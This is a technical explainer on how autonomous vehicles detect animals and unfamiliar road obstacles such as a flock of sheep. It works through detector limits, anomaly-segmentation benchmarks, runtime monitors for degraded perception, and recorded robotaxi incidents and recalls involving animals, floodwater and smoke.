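Once a vehicle has worked out where the road runs, it still has to detect what is on it. Many detectors can recognise sheep, but a goat, a llama or a fallen hay bale could also block the road, and no set of training images covers every possible obstacle.

### Detectors with a fixed list

Most detectors are closed-set, meaning they can only output classes from the fixed list they were trained on. The 19 standard classes in Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street scenes, include no animals. MS COCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs, has labels for sheep, cows and dogs, but not for goats, camels or kangaroos.

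A segmentation network has to give every pixel a class. It computes a raw score *s* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Suppose a network with no animal class scores a patch of wool at 2 for "person", 1 for "vegetation" and 0 for "road". Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, scores of −8, −9 and −10 would give the same probabilities, even though none of the classes fits. In both cases, the network labels the wool a person with moderate confidence.

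Labelling the wool as a person is fairly harmless, since the vehicle will brake, but labelling it as vegetation or road is much worse. Such errors carry over into planning and control (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026, *SAFe*).

Detectors that draw boxes around objects can also miss an animal. They discard any box whose best score falls below a threshold, so an unfamiliar animal may produce no box, and the planning software then receives data showing an empty road. Open-set detection is meant to fix both failures by adding a "none of these" label.

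### Volvo's kangaroos

Volvo designed its large-animal detection for moose, reindeer and cows, which are big and fairly slow. According to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars*, the company sent a team to the Australian Capital Territory in 2015 to film kangaroos. In 2017, after 18 months of study, it still had no reliable way to detect them. David Pickett, Volvo's technical manager in Australia, said that a kangaroo in mid-air looks further away than it is, then looks closer when it lands.

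A common way to estimate distance with one camera is to find the lowest visible point of an object, assume that it touches a flat road, and calculate the distance from the point's angle below the horizon. If the camera is at height *c* and the lowest point is at height *b* above the road, an object at distance *d* appears to be at *d* × *c* / (*c* − *b*). For a camera at 1.3 m, a kangaroo 30 m away and half a metre off the ground appears to be 49 m away.

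Sheep rarely leave the ground, but grass can hide their feet. If it covers the lowest 30 cm of a sheep 30 m away, the same calculation puts the sheep at 39 m. The error always makes the animal seem further away, which delays braking. Lidar and radar avoid the problem because they measure distance directly. Volvo's planned system included radar, so the hopping may not have been the only difficulty.

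A network trained on plenty of kangaroo footage might cope well with kangaroos today. But Ackerman argues in *A Cow-llision Alert System for Driving in India* that a fleet trained in one region will not work equally reliably in another, since even traffic signals differ between American states.

### What a flock adds

Individual sheep are harder to detect in a flock of sixty than alone. Many detectors propose several boxes for each animal and then delete the duplicates. If the intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes, which is their shared area divided by their combined area, is above a limit, often 0.5, the software keeps only the higher-scoring box. Suppose two equally tall sheep are seen from the side, each 1.2 m long, with one standing 0.3 m ahead of the other. Their boxes share 0.9 m of a combined 1.5 m, so the IoU is 0.6 and the software deletes one box, even though each box marks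 a different sheep.

The vehicle can brake for a flock without counting the animals, because it only needs to know where the near edge is. Telling individual animals apart matters more when the flock thins out and the vehicle has to determine whether the last one has gone. A ewe 0.8 m tall hides a lamb 0.4 m tall from both lidar and cameras, and when the ewe walks off, the lamb may be standing just in front of the bumper. A sheep that is lying down is about half its usual height and shows no legs, so it may look like a pale rock to a detector trained mainly on standing animals.

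Changing outlines also cause tracking errors. A simple tracker calculates the centre of each box and matches it to the nearest centre in the next frame. If the boxes around two sheep merge, the centre jumps sideways, and the software may record a sudden movement that neither animal made. If one sheep disappears behind another for half a second, the tracker can assign it the other's identity and direction when it reappears.

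### Cattle detectors tested on Indian roads

Cows are common on roads in much of India. Ackerman describes a cow detector developed by Sachin Sharma and Dharmesh Shah at Gujarat Technological University and trained on 900 images of cows. It recognised single cows in video about 80 per cent of the time, and the researchers were still working on detecting cows in different orientations, weather and lighting.

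Gupta, Chand and Kavati (2020), in *Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a newer network, Mask R-CNN, trained on COCO. They tested it on YouTube dashcam clips filmed in India, the United States, Australia and elsewhere. The network found 83.33 per cent of the cows in the clips (recall), and 86.95 per cent of its cow detections were correct (precision). For dogs, recall was 85.58 per cent and precision was 84.12 per cent.

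Gupta and colleagues list the size of the test samples as a limitation. A detector that found 20 of 24 cows and made three false detections would match the cow figures, so the sample may have been tiny, although a larger one could give the same percentages.

Sheep in a flock share the same breed, light and background, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the others. If the misses were independent, a detector with a recall of 83 per cent would miss all four sheep walking abreast at the front in only about one frame in 1,300. Detecting the sheep at the front also does not make the detector more likely to find a lamb trailing behind the flock.

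The next step in the Indian system is a bigger problem for the example lane because it relies on painted lane lines. The software detects the lines and sends a "stop" alert if an animal is between them. If the animal is outside them, the software tracks its direction over five frames and sends the alert early if the animal is close and moving towards the lane. This predictive step caught 84.18 per cent of the animals that later entered the lane. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the lane detection goes wrong where there are no markings, so on an unmarked lane the system could detect a sheep correctly and still place it off the road.

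### Obstacles without a name

A vehicle can avoid hitting an object without identifying it. Class-agnostic detection looks for anything that rises from the road. With lidar, the software first estimates the ground surface and removes the points on it. It then groups the remaining points that are close together, perhaps within half a metre, and reports the position and size of each group. It would probably report the flock as one obstacle about 17 m long, which is accurate enough for braking.

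The weak point is the height below which the software treats points as ground. At 30 cm, it could mistake a lamb lying on the tarmac for road surface, while at 10 cm it treats tufts of grass as obstacles. An adaptation of Autoware for building sites had the same problem with rocks and uneven ground.

Stereo vision does a similar job with two cameras. A nearby object appears in a different place in the two images, and the size of this shift, called disparity, is *fB* / *Z*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the cameras and *Z* is the distance to the object. Suppose *f* is 1,000 pixels, *B* is 0.3 m and the cameras are 1.3 m above the road. A sheep 0.8 m tall at 40 m has a disparity of 7.5 pixels. The road visible just above its back is 104 m away and has a disparity of 2.9 pixels, so the sheep stands out. For a kitten 15 cm tall at the same distance, the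 difference is less than one pixel.

Neither method needs a photograph of the animal in its training data, so both would work for a kangaroo or a llama. Both can miss a flat object, or a low one at long range, because it looks much like the road. They also don't predict what the object will do next. A planner should treat a hay bale and a ewe of the same size differently, so a class label is still useful when the detector can supply one. An occupancy network can also mark a cell as occupied by something it has no specific class for.

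### Scoring how unfamiliar each pixel is

Anomaly segmentation scores each pixel of the camera image by how unlike the training data it is. The simplest score is one minus the highest class probability. For the patch of wool, this is 1 − 0.67, or 0.33. This score has the same softmax problem, because if the network classifies a sheep as vegetation with 95 per cent confidence, the sheep's anomaly score is only 0.05.

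Researchers compare methods on a few public benchmarks. Lost and Found contains small hazards on real roads, and Fishyscapes combines a version of it with a "Static" set of synthetic anomalies. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) has one track for any previously unseen object and another for obstacles on the road. They mostly use the following measures:

- Average precision (AP) summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect score is 100 per cent.
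- FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous pixels. Lower is better.

Scores on *SegmentMeIfYouCan* have risen quickly. The table draws on comparisons by Delić and colleagues and by Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) in *LARAD*. It includes three earlier methods, PEBAL, UNO and UEM, for reference. All figures are percentages.

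| Method | Any unseen object: AP | Any unseen object: FPR95 | Road obstacles: AP | Road obstacles: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1 | 40.8 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| UEM (2025) | 95.6 | 4.7 | 94.4 | 0.1 |
| *LARAD* (2026) | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |
| *SAFe* (2026) | 95.9 | 4.1 | 95.5 | 0.04 |

*SAFe* starts from DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network that turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, *z*. For each Cityscapes class *y*, Delić and colleagues train a model of which values of *z* are typical. The overall likelihood of a patch is then

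*p*(*z*) = Σ *p*(*z* | *y*) *P*(*y*)

where *P*(*y*) is how common the class is. Unlike softmax, this sum can be low for every class at once, so wool that fits none of the 19 classes can get a high anomaly score. Another network, SAM3, outlines the objects in the image, and the software averages the score within each outline. Finally, SAM3 marks everything that matches the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky", and the software resets those areas to the lowest score in the image. This removes many false alarms, but it could also erase a sheep lying in long grass if SAM3 includes the animal in the "vegetation" area.

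Older methods learned from pictures with foreign objects pasted in, so they tended to detect strange textures and overlook familiar things in the wrong place. *LARAD* addresses this with over 6,000 training images, which Mu and colleagues created by moving ordinary background objects from Cityscapes onto the road. These images raised the AP on another benchmark, RoadAnomaly, from 92.08 to 94.13 per cent. The approach suits livestock, because a sheep that is normal behind a hedge becomes a hazard on the road. However, the method relies on the layout of the scene, and a flock that covers the lane hides much of it. Its second stage skips every patch whose simple anomaly score is 0.1 or less, so a sheep that the first stage confidently labels as vegetation gets no further check. Mu and colleagues also report false alarms for a carriage and distant mountains.

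These scores are less reassuring than they look. The first track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* has only 100 images, so it can contain few herds, if any. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises one earlier benchmark for focusing on towns that resemble those in Cityscapes, and for counting children and bicycles as anomalies although the Cityscapes training images include them. On ISSU, a larger and newer benchmark, *SAFe* does much worse at detecting general anomalies. When Delić and colleagues trained it on Cityscapes, its AP was about 30 per cent and its FPR95 was between 17 and 20 per cent. Training on ISSU's own images raised the AP to between 54 and 59 per cent. *SAFe* did far better on ISSU's road obstacles, with an AP of at least 85 per cent.

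Different papers can also report different scores for the same method. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, Mu and colleagues list an AP of 93.55 per cent for a method called PixOOD, while Delić and colleagues list 40.6 per cent, or 73.1 per cent with their own clean-up steps. The two papers cite different versions of PixOOD and may have used different images, so a gap of a few points between methods means little unless one team tested both.

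Pixel scores are also a poor measure of whether a method finds every animal. FPR95 is measured with 5 per cent of anomalous pixels missed, and those could include an entire lamb. Delić and colleagues also scored *SAFe* on separating individual objects. Its AP was only 17.7 to 41.7 per cent on three test sets, though this was better than the methods they compared it with. *SAFe* is also far too slow to drive with, because it takes 7.7 seconds per image, in which time a vehicle at 60 km/h travels 128 m. *LARAD* processes nearly 14 images a second on a powerful graphics card, or one every 1.2 m at that speed.

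### Detectors that take words

Open-vocabulary detectors look for objects named in text rather than a fixed list of categories. They build on networks such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures to represent images and words as lists of numbers that can be compared. To detect llamas, a developer adds the word "llama", and the software marks the parts of the image whose numbers are closest to those for the word. The developer doesn't have to collect and label llama photographs first, but CLIP's own training data must have included enough of them.

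Language also helps networks detect anomalies. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) raised the AP of an existing network on Lost and Found from 46.0 to 69.5 per cent. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reached 75.01 per cent using prompts for out-of-distribution objects. Both scores are well below the best on *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, but small objects on a road are harder to detect than a large animal.

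The approach still depends on someone thinking of the right words. Delić and colleagues make this criticism of VL4AD, an earlier method that needs a hand-written dictionary of concepts. A broad word such as "animal" covers more cases than "sheep", but it won't find a hay bale. Mu and colleagues add that such models have no explicit means of judging whether an object belongs where it is. For the example lane, a sensible arrangement would be to use lidar or stereo cameras to detect anything solid, and the words to identify it.

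### Animals that carry transmitters

Some inventors prefer to have the animal wear a device that signals to the vehicle. *Automated control of interactions between self-driving vehicles and animals* (Gordon, Kozloski and colleagues, 2016), a patent obtained by IBM, describes a transceiver that signals the animal's predicted movement. The vehicle combines this signal with its own speed and direction to calculate the probability of an encounter, and changes its speed or course if that probability exceeds a set value. The patent also covers a second animal approaching the first, and a collar that reports whether a dog is on its leash.

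Researchers at King Faisal University in Saudi Arabia proposed a similar system for camels. Each camel would carry a GPS beacon, and a unit in the car would warn the driver by text message when a camel was on a nearby road. Ackerman reports that a test appeared to succeed but that nobody seems to have deployed the system.

Tagging every camel in a desert is a large undertaking, and a vehicle that receives no signal can never assume that the road is clear. A herded flock is easier, because one transmitter on the herder could warn vehicles about all sixty sheep. Its signal could reach a vehicle before the bend and replace the second person whom the Highway Code recommends sending ahead. It would not reveal a lamb that has fallen 30 m behind, so the vehicle would still need to detect animals itself.

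### What a false alarm costs

Lowering any detector's threshold can help it find more animals, but also makes it react to more shadows and puddles. A vehicle that processes 10 frames a second handles 36,000 an hour, so one false alarm per 10,000 frames means 3.6 an hour. If the vehicle meets a flock once in 1,000 hours of driving, it will have 3,600 false alarms for every real flock.

Gupta and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 0.026 per cent of "patterns", a term they do not define. If a pattern is one frame, that would be about nine false alarms an hour. The benchmark scores cannot be converted into an hourly rate, because they count wrong pixels rather than false alarms. In an image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, an FPR95 of 0.04 per cent allows about 800 wrong pixels. These could form one imaginary obstacle 29 pixels square in every frame, or a harmless fringe around real objects.

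Waiting for three consecutive detections removes most one-off errors. It delays the response by 0.2 seconds, or 3.3 m of travel at 60 km/h. But errors often persist, because a reflection that looks like an animal in one frame usually looks like one in the next.

Braking for something that isn't there is called phantom braking, and it can cause a crash. Suppose an automated vehicle at 60 km/h brakes hard with a car following one second, or 17 m, behind. If the driver of that car takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 25 m before it starts to brake, so it will hit the automated vehicle even if its brakes are just as good. The jolt alone can hurt people on board, including test drivers.

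There is little public evidence on how often automated vehicles brake when nothing is in the way, known as phantom braking. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride*, reports that some robotaxi riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. Rider reports can't establish a rate of phantom braking because a sudden stop may be a correct response to an animal in the road. Measuring the problem would require counting needless stops per hour and the injuries they cause to passengers and test drivers.

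A designer can still work out roughly where the threshold should be. If a collision is *k* times as bad as a needless stop, braking is worthwhile when the probability of a real obstacle is above 1 / (*k* + 1). If *k* is 100, the vehicle should brake when the probability is above about 1 per cent. Easing off the accelerator does much less harm than an emergency stop, so it makes sense at an even lower probability, and it gives the sensors time to collect better evidence. A flock is large and stays in view, so the evidence should build up quickly.

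### Encounters on public roads

Most recorded encounters between driverless vehicles and animals involve a single small animal. Waymo told Gizmodo that its taxi had stopped to pick up passengers and that a cat named KitKat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". This case is more relevant to a flock than most accidents with pets, because a vehicle that has waited among sheep also has to start from a standstill with animals close by. A forward-facing detector, however good, will not detect a lamb beneath the car.

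A Waymo taxi struck a dog soon afterwards. The dog was small and off its leash in the roadway, according to the company's statement in Landymore's *Children Sob as Waymo Runs Over Dog*. Dagens PS reports that the dog had severe hip injuries and that its owners, who could not afford the treatment, had it put down. People disagree about whether a human driver could have saved either animal. Two years earlier, a small dog was killed in a collision with a Waymo car in San Francisco, as Fortune (2023) reported.

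CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* (2025) describes a clip in which two small dogs run out from behind parked vehicles, children chase them, and the taxi brakes in time. Waymo chose and posted the clip itself, so it shows that the system can react in time but gives little evidence of how often it does.

In the spring of 2026, a car from the developer Avride killed a duck near her nest in Austin, Texas. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a resident who said that the car did not slow down at all, that it had just run a stop sign, and that the person in the driver's seat did not have their hands on the wheel. Avride denied that the car had run the stop sign, citing the vehicle's data. It said it was investigating the collision and would temporarily keep its cars off the roads around a nearby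 lake.

The software may have missed the duck, in which case a better sensor could help. Or it may have detected something and classified it as too small to brake for, which would call for a different threshold or rule.

This record includes almost no herds, and no company or regulator appears to publish a systematic account of how driverless vehicles have dealt with them. MustShareNews' *Car wrecked after driver crashes into 6 cattle in China* reports that a human driver hit a herd on a highway in Guangdong at about 3 a.m. on 30 July 2026, in the rain, and killed six cattle. The driver said his headlights had become dim and a vehicle alongside left him little room to swerve. The crash is of limited use as a comparison for the sheep in the lane, because the cattle were loose at night on a fast road and the sheep are walking with a herder.

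### Cameras, lidar and grey kittens

The difficulty of detecting small animals at night has also revived an old dispute about sensors. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. On 3 October 2026, Elon Musk announced that the service in Austin would run until 11 p.m., an hour later than before. Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that Musk wrote that the main remaining problem was to avoid running over pets that are hard to see, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Waymo's taxis, which also have lidar and radar, operate around the clock.

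Musk has long called lidar "a fool's errand". *האתגר המפתיע של המונית האוטונומית של מאסק* ("The surprising challenge of Musk's autonomous taxi"), an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports his argument that ordinary cameras can see very well in the dark if the AI analyses the photon count. According to Tesla's manuals, poor lighting can impair what the cameras record. Globes also reports that the American road safety regulator is investigating how Tesla's camera system handles sun glare, fog and dust, though not cats or night driving specifically.

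Musk's claim has some basis in physics. Suppose each pixel of tarmac collects 100 photons and each pixel of a slightly paler kitten collects 110. Random variation in a count of 100 is about √100, or 10, which is as large as the difference, so one pixel isn't enough to tell them apart. But with the same focal length as before, a kitten 15 cm tall and 30 cm long covers about 110 pixels at 20 m. Averaged over those pixels, the difference is about ten times the noise. At 40 m, the kitten covers a quarter as many pixels and receives a quarter as much light from the headlights, so the difference is less than three times the noise. Real tarmac also has patches and stains that differ in brightness by more than 10 per cent, and counting photons more carefully doesn't remove those differences.

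Lidar doesn't depend on this contrast, but few of its beams hit a small, distant animal. At 40 m, a kitten of that height spans about 0.2 degrees, so a 128-beam lidar like the one in *Ithaca365* would place roughly one beam on it. Playtech's *Elon Musk explică de ce Tesla Robotaxi nu circulă toată noaptea* ("Elon Musk explains why Tesla's robotaxi doesn't run all night") says that Waymo's latest system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars so that each type can compensate for the others' weaknesses. It adds that Musk's remark doesn't prove that a camera-only vehicle can't become safe.

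Cars with lidar ran over and killed the cat and dog in San Francisco, so the sensor clearly isn't sufficient on its own. These cases don't settle which approach is better, because neither company has published comparable figures for animals detected and missed per kilometre. Either approach should detect sixty pale sheep on dark tarmac in daylight. The choice of sensors matters more for a dark-fleeced ewe still lying in the lane at dusk after the flock has passed.

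## How can the vehicle know that it cannot see well enough?

When a detector misses a dark ewe at dusk, its output is the same as for an empty lane. The planning software therefore also needs an estimate of how reliable that output is. Software called a runtime monitor provides this estimate during the drive.

Three failures could send a vehicle into the flock. It may miss the hazard, for example by classifying a sheep in long grass as vegetation. It may detect the sheep but respond wrongly, perhaps by slowing to 20 km/h and driving on. Or low sun may spoil the camera image without the software detecting this, so the vehicle keeps driving at a speed suited to a clearer view.

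If the vehicle misses a hazard, more training images or another sensor may fix the problem. If it responds wrongly to a hazard, it needs different planning rules. If its perception degrades without being noticed, it needs a monitor. These failures overlap, because poor perception usually causes harm by making the vehicle miss hazards. But a developer who confuses them may spend months retraining a detector that was working.

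### Confidence and calibration

The cheapest monitor is the probability that a network already attaches to each result. It is useful only if the network is calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the detections it makes with 90 per cent confidence are correct. Researchers often measure this by sorting detections into groups of similar confidence and calculating

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

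where *n*ᵦ is the number of detections in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose a detector makes 600 detections at 95 per cent confidence, of which 90 per cent are correct, and 400 at 70 per cent, of which 60 per cent are correct. The first group is 5 points too confident and the second 10 points, so the calibration error is 7 points.

A common fix is to divide all the network's raw scores by a constant before softmax converts them into probabilities. With a constant of 2, the patch of wool that scored 67 per cent for "person" drops to 51 per cent, while "vegetation" rises from 24 to 31 per cent. The order of the classes stays the same, so the fix lowers the network's confidence without correcting any label.

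Developers choose the constant to suit ordinary driving, so it is less useful when the vehicle meets a flock. If one detection in 10,000 involves sheep and the network gets every one of those wrong at 95 per cent confidence, they add less than 0.01 percentage points to the calibration error, and the network could still pass a calibration test. Confidence also gives no warning about an animal that the detector misses altogether, because only detections receive a confidence score.

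### Agreement between several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks, often about five, that developers train on the same task from different random starting points. The networks' outputs tend to be similar for familiar scenes and different for unfamiliar ones, so the spread of the outputs is a measure of uncertainty.

Suppose five networks estimate the distance from the middle of the example lane to the left edge of the tarmac, 20 m ahead. When the lane is clear, their estimates are 1.70, 1.72, 1.75, 1.78 and 1.80 m, with a standard deviation of 4 cm. When sheep are on the lane, the estimates are 0.9, 1.2, 1.7, 2.3 and 2.9 m. The average barely changes, but the standard deviation rises to 0.8 m, which equals the gap between the car's side and the ditch.

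An ensemble can also separate two kinds of doubt. If every network gives a pixel a 50 per cent chance of being road, they agree that the image is ambiguous, perhaps because the light is poor. If half of them answer 99 per cent and half answer 1 per cent, the average is again 50 per cent, but the cause is that the training did not settle the matter. The usual measure is

disagreement = *H*(average *p*) − average *H*(*p*)

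where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty of a single yes-or-no answer in bits. The disagreement is 0 bits in the first case and 0.92 in the second. This is useful to a planner, since driving slowly closer will often clear up an ambiguous image, whereas a network that has never encountered a llama may stay confused at any distance.

However, networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In the 2025 snow simulation by Gamerdinger and colleagues, which did not test ensembles, the detector that still scored 62 per cent in deep snow had apparently learned the simulation's standard two-lane layout. Five copies of it would probably all draw the same two lanes on a single-track road, so the ensemble would show little uncertainty despite being wrong.

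Ensembles also require a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues' off-road network processes 3.73 frames per second. Five copies run one after another on the same computer would need 1.3 seconds per result, during which a vehicle at 60 km/h travels 22 m.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single estimate into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. It needs a set of past cases in which someone measured the true value, and it works even if the network isn't calibrated.

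Suppose a team surveys the edge of the tarmac at 19 places and compares it with the network's estimate from 20 m away. Sorted by size, the errors are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 17, 20, 22, 26, 31, 38 and 55 cm. If the next case is like these, its error is equally likely to fall into any of the 20 positions before, between or after them. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th error is therefore 18 in 20, or 90 per cent. In general, for *n* past cases and a permitted failure rate *α*, the margin is the error at position

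⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here the margin is 38 cm. If the network places the left edge 1.75 m from the middle of the lane, the true edge is at least 1.37 m away in 90 per cent of cases or more. The side of a centred car is 0.95 m from the middle, so the planner can count on 42 cm.

At 95 per cent, the margin is the largest error, 55 cm, which reduces the room beside the car from the estimated 80 cm to 25 cm. At 99 per cent, the formula requires the 20th error, but there are only 19, so the method gives no finite margin. Few other monitors show so clearly that there is too little evidence. The team would need at least 99 cases.

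The guarantee holds only if the new case resembles the old ones, and the team surveyed a lane without sheep. If a flock makes every error three times as large, the 38 cm margin will cover only about half the cases. New measurements taken behind flocks would restore the guarantee, but the margin would then be 1.14 m, which is more than the car has to spare. A planner should therefore reject any path along that edge.

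Even a valid guarantee holds only on average over all cases. A margin that holds 90 per cent of the time might hold on every straight but fail at most bends. Frames recorded a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so 19 frames from one drive provide far less evidence than frames from 19 separate lanes.

### Scores for unfamiliar scenes

The anomaly detectors that look for strange objects on the road have a counterpart that scores the whole scene. A network reduces the image to a list of numbers *z*, and the software calculates how far this lies from the average training image *μ*:

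*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

The matrix **Σ** shows how much the numbers normally vary, individually and together. If each image is described by a single number, and the training images average 40 with a standard deviation of 5, an image that scores 60 has a distance of 4. The vehicle can treat any image beyond a chosen distance as out of distribution.

Unfamiliar scenes are not always dangerous, though. Blossom covering the tarmac might score as high as a flock of sheep. The hidden ditch would probably score low, because a lane with grass on both sides is a common sight in the countryside.

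The threshold may also not suit a new place. In Delić and colleagues' 2026 tests, *SAFe* had an FPR95 of 0.04 per cent on one obstacle benchmark, but 17 to 20 per cent on general anomalies in ISSU after training on Cityscapes. The two tasks differ, so the change of scenery does not explain the whole gap. Still, a monitor that wrongly flagged a sixth of an ordinary view would give constant false alarms, and its developers would have to raise the threshold until it missed real problems.

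### Checks between sensors and against the map

Two sensors that measure the same thing in different ways can check each other. If grass hides a sheep's feet, for example, a camera may place the animal at 39 m when lidar measures 30 m. To decide whether such a gap matters, software divides it by the error it would expect:

|*a* − *b*| / √(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵦ²)

If the camera's usual error at that range is 3 m and the lidar's is a few centimetres, the result is 3, which would rarely happen by chance. The vehicle can then brake for the nearer distance without first working out which sensor is wrong.

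Agreement between the camera and lidar is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both sensors can be wrong for the same reason. Over the ditch, the camera image shows level grass and the lidar pulses return from the tips of the blades, so a cross-check would not reveal a problem.

It is more useful to compare the lidar readings with a map made when the lane was clear. At the flock, the lidar measures surfaces up to 0.8 m above the mapped tarmac, while the hedges and gateposts still match. This suggests that something is covering the road. If the hedges don't match either, the vehicle has probably lost its position or has an old map. A monitor that reported both cases as "map error" would reject the map even when it was the best evidence of where the road runs.

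The 2026 experiment with *M²-Occ* suggests that the vehicle should compare the map with raw measurements rather than a network's output. Without the front camera, an ordinary network's output had no road ahead, which a check against the map would catch. *M²-Occ* filled in the missing road, so its output would pass the same check even though the vehicle had no forward view.

### The length of road in view

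A vehicle can also measure how far along its path the sensors detect the ground, which does not require a list of objects. The measured distance ends at the first row of sheep, whether the software classifies them as sheep, people or nothing in particular.

In fog or smoke, a camera can estimate how far it can see from the loss of contrast. An object at distance *d* keeps a fraction e^(−*kd*) of its original contrast, where *k* depends on the thickness of the fog or smoke. The limit of visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, about 3/*k*. If *k* is 0.05 per metre, the limit is about 60 m.

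With lidar, the software looks for the point where returns from the road surface stop, but it must allow for the spacing of the beams. A sensor 1.8 m up with beams 0.18 degrees apart places successive returns on a flat road nearly 3 m apart at 40 m and 11 m apart at 80 m, so a short gap far away is weak evidence that the road is hidden. Wet tarmac can reflect the pulses away from the sensor and make the visible road seem shorter than it is. Grass over a ditch has the opposite effect because its returns look like solid ground.

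The measurement prevents the planner from treating "no obstacle detected within 60 m" as if it meant "road detected for 60 m". A sensor covered in mud would also detect no obstacle, so the planner must use the distance over which road was detected to determine how much of the unknown space has become known.

### Checks on the design domain

An ADS should also check that it is still inside its operational design domain. Some conditions are easy to verify, such as the type of road, the speed limit and the time of day. Others, such as fog, are harder to check against their permitted limits because they can impair the sensors that measure them.

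Livestock poses the same problem. If the designers exclude roads with animals on them, the vehicle leaves its domain when it meets sheep, but it can tell only by detecting them, so the domain check adds no information beyond the detection. The check would help earlier if the map marked the lanes that farmers use to move animals, ideally with dates and times.

Designers will want several of these monitors, but they must fail for different reasons. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of degraded scenes will both miss the same scene only 1 per cent of the time if their failures are independent, but they could miss the same 10 per cent if both rely on one camera that the sun can dazzle.

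### Floodwater that the vehicle had detected

Recorded failures of driverless fleets in the United States provide a test of the three-way division. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect there must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the national regulator. The remedy for an ADS can be a software update that does not require a workshop visit.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the taxi detected "potentially untraversable flood water" but continued at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), describes the defect as vehicles slowing and then driving into standing water.

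This is the clearest recorded case of a wrong response. More training in recognising water would not obviously have helped, because the software had already recognised it. But the word "potentially" is also consistent with a perception failure. A sensor above muddy water can't easily measure its depth, so the software may have underestimated it. In its document, NHTSA does not explain why the vehicle drove on.

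Slowing down is a reasonable compromise when the software is uncertain, provided the vehicle uses the extra time to collect more information. Without new information, slowing down only delays reaching the water. The threshold for stopping should then depend on the possible harm, as it does when the vehicle brakes for a possible animal, so even a small chance of deep water can justify a stop.

Waymo first tightened its design domain on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. According to NHTSA, a final remedy was still under development on 11 May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its taxis were entering flooded streets. This suggests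 the restrictions had not solved the problem, though some of those streets may have been slower roads that the recall did not cover.

Water hides the road surface, as sheep do, so the rule about stopping applies to both. A vehicle that has detected something it may not be able to cross should not creep into it because it has not decided what to do. Floods and flocks have little else in common. Floodwater is flat and can look like wet tarmac, while sheep stand well above the road and give strong lidar returns. Floodwater is more like the ditch in the lane, where level grass hides the depth. Waymo's remedy also cannot be copied directly, because a weather forecast warns of floods but not of a farmer moving sheep.

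### Smoke, and a person on the ground

Two months later, on 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene in Las Vegas. The scene was not coned off, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under remote guidance.

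NHTSA's (2026) letter about the recall of 105 vehicles describes software that may fail to detect heavy smoke and so let a vehicle enter an area of low visibility. The smoke was a hazard in itself, and it also kept the vehicle from detecting the fire crew behind it. Because the vehicle missed the smoke, it did not recognize that its view was degraded. The hard braking suggests that the software detected something solid only at close range. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) adds that the recall came a week after a senior American official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews.

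Zoox's update added smoke detection, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. That is a sensible fix for smoke, but if it only adds smoke to a list of things the vehicle recognizes, it won't help with a dust cloud or a burst steam pipe. Measuring how much of the road the vehicle can see would work for all three.

A flock in clear air hides the ground but, unlike smoke, leaves the hedges, the herder and the sky in view, and the vehicle can measure the distance to the nearest animal precisely. The effect is much closer to smoke on a dry track, where sixty sheep can raise enough dust to hide the rear of the flock and the person walking there.

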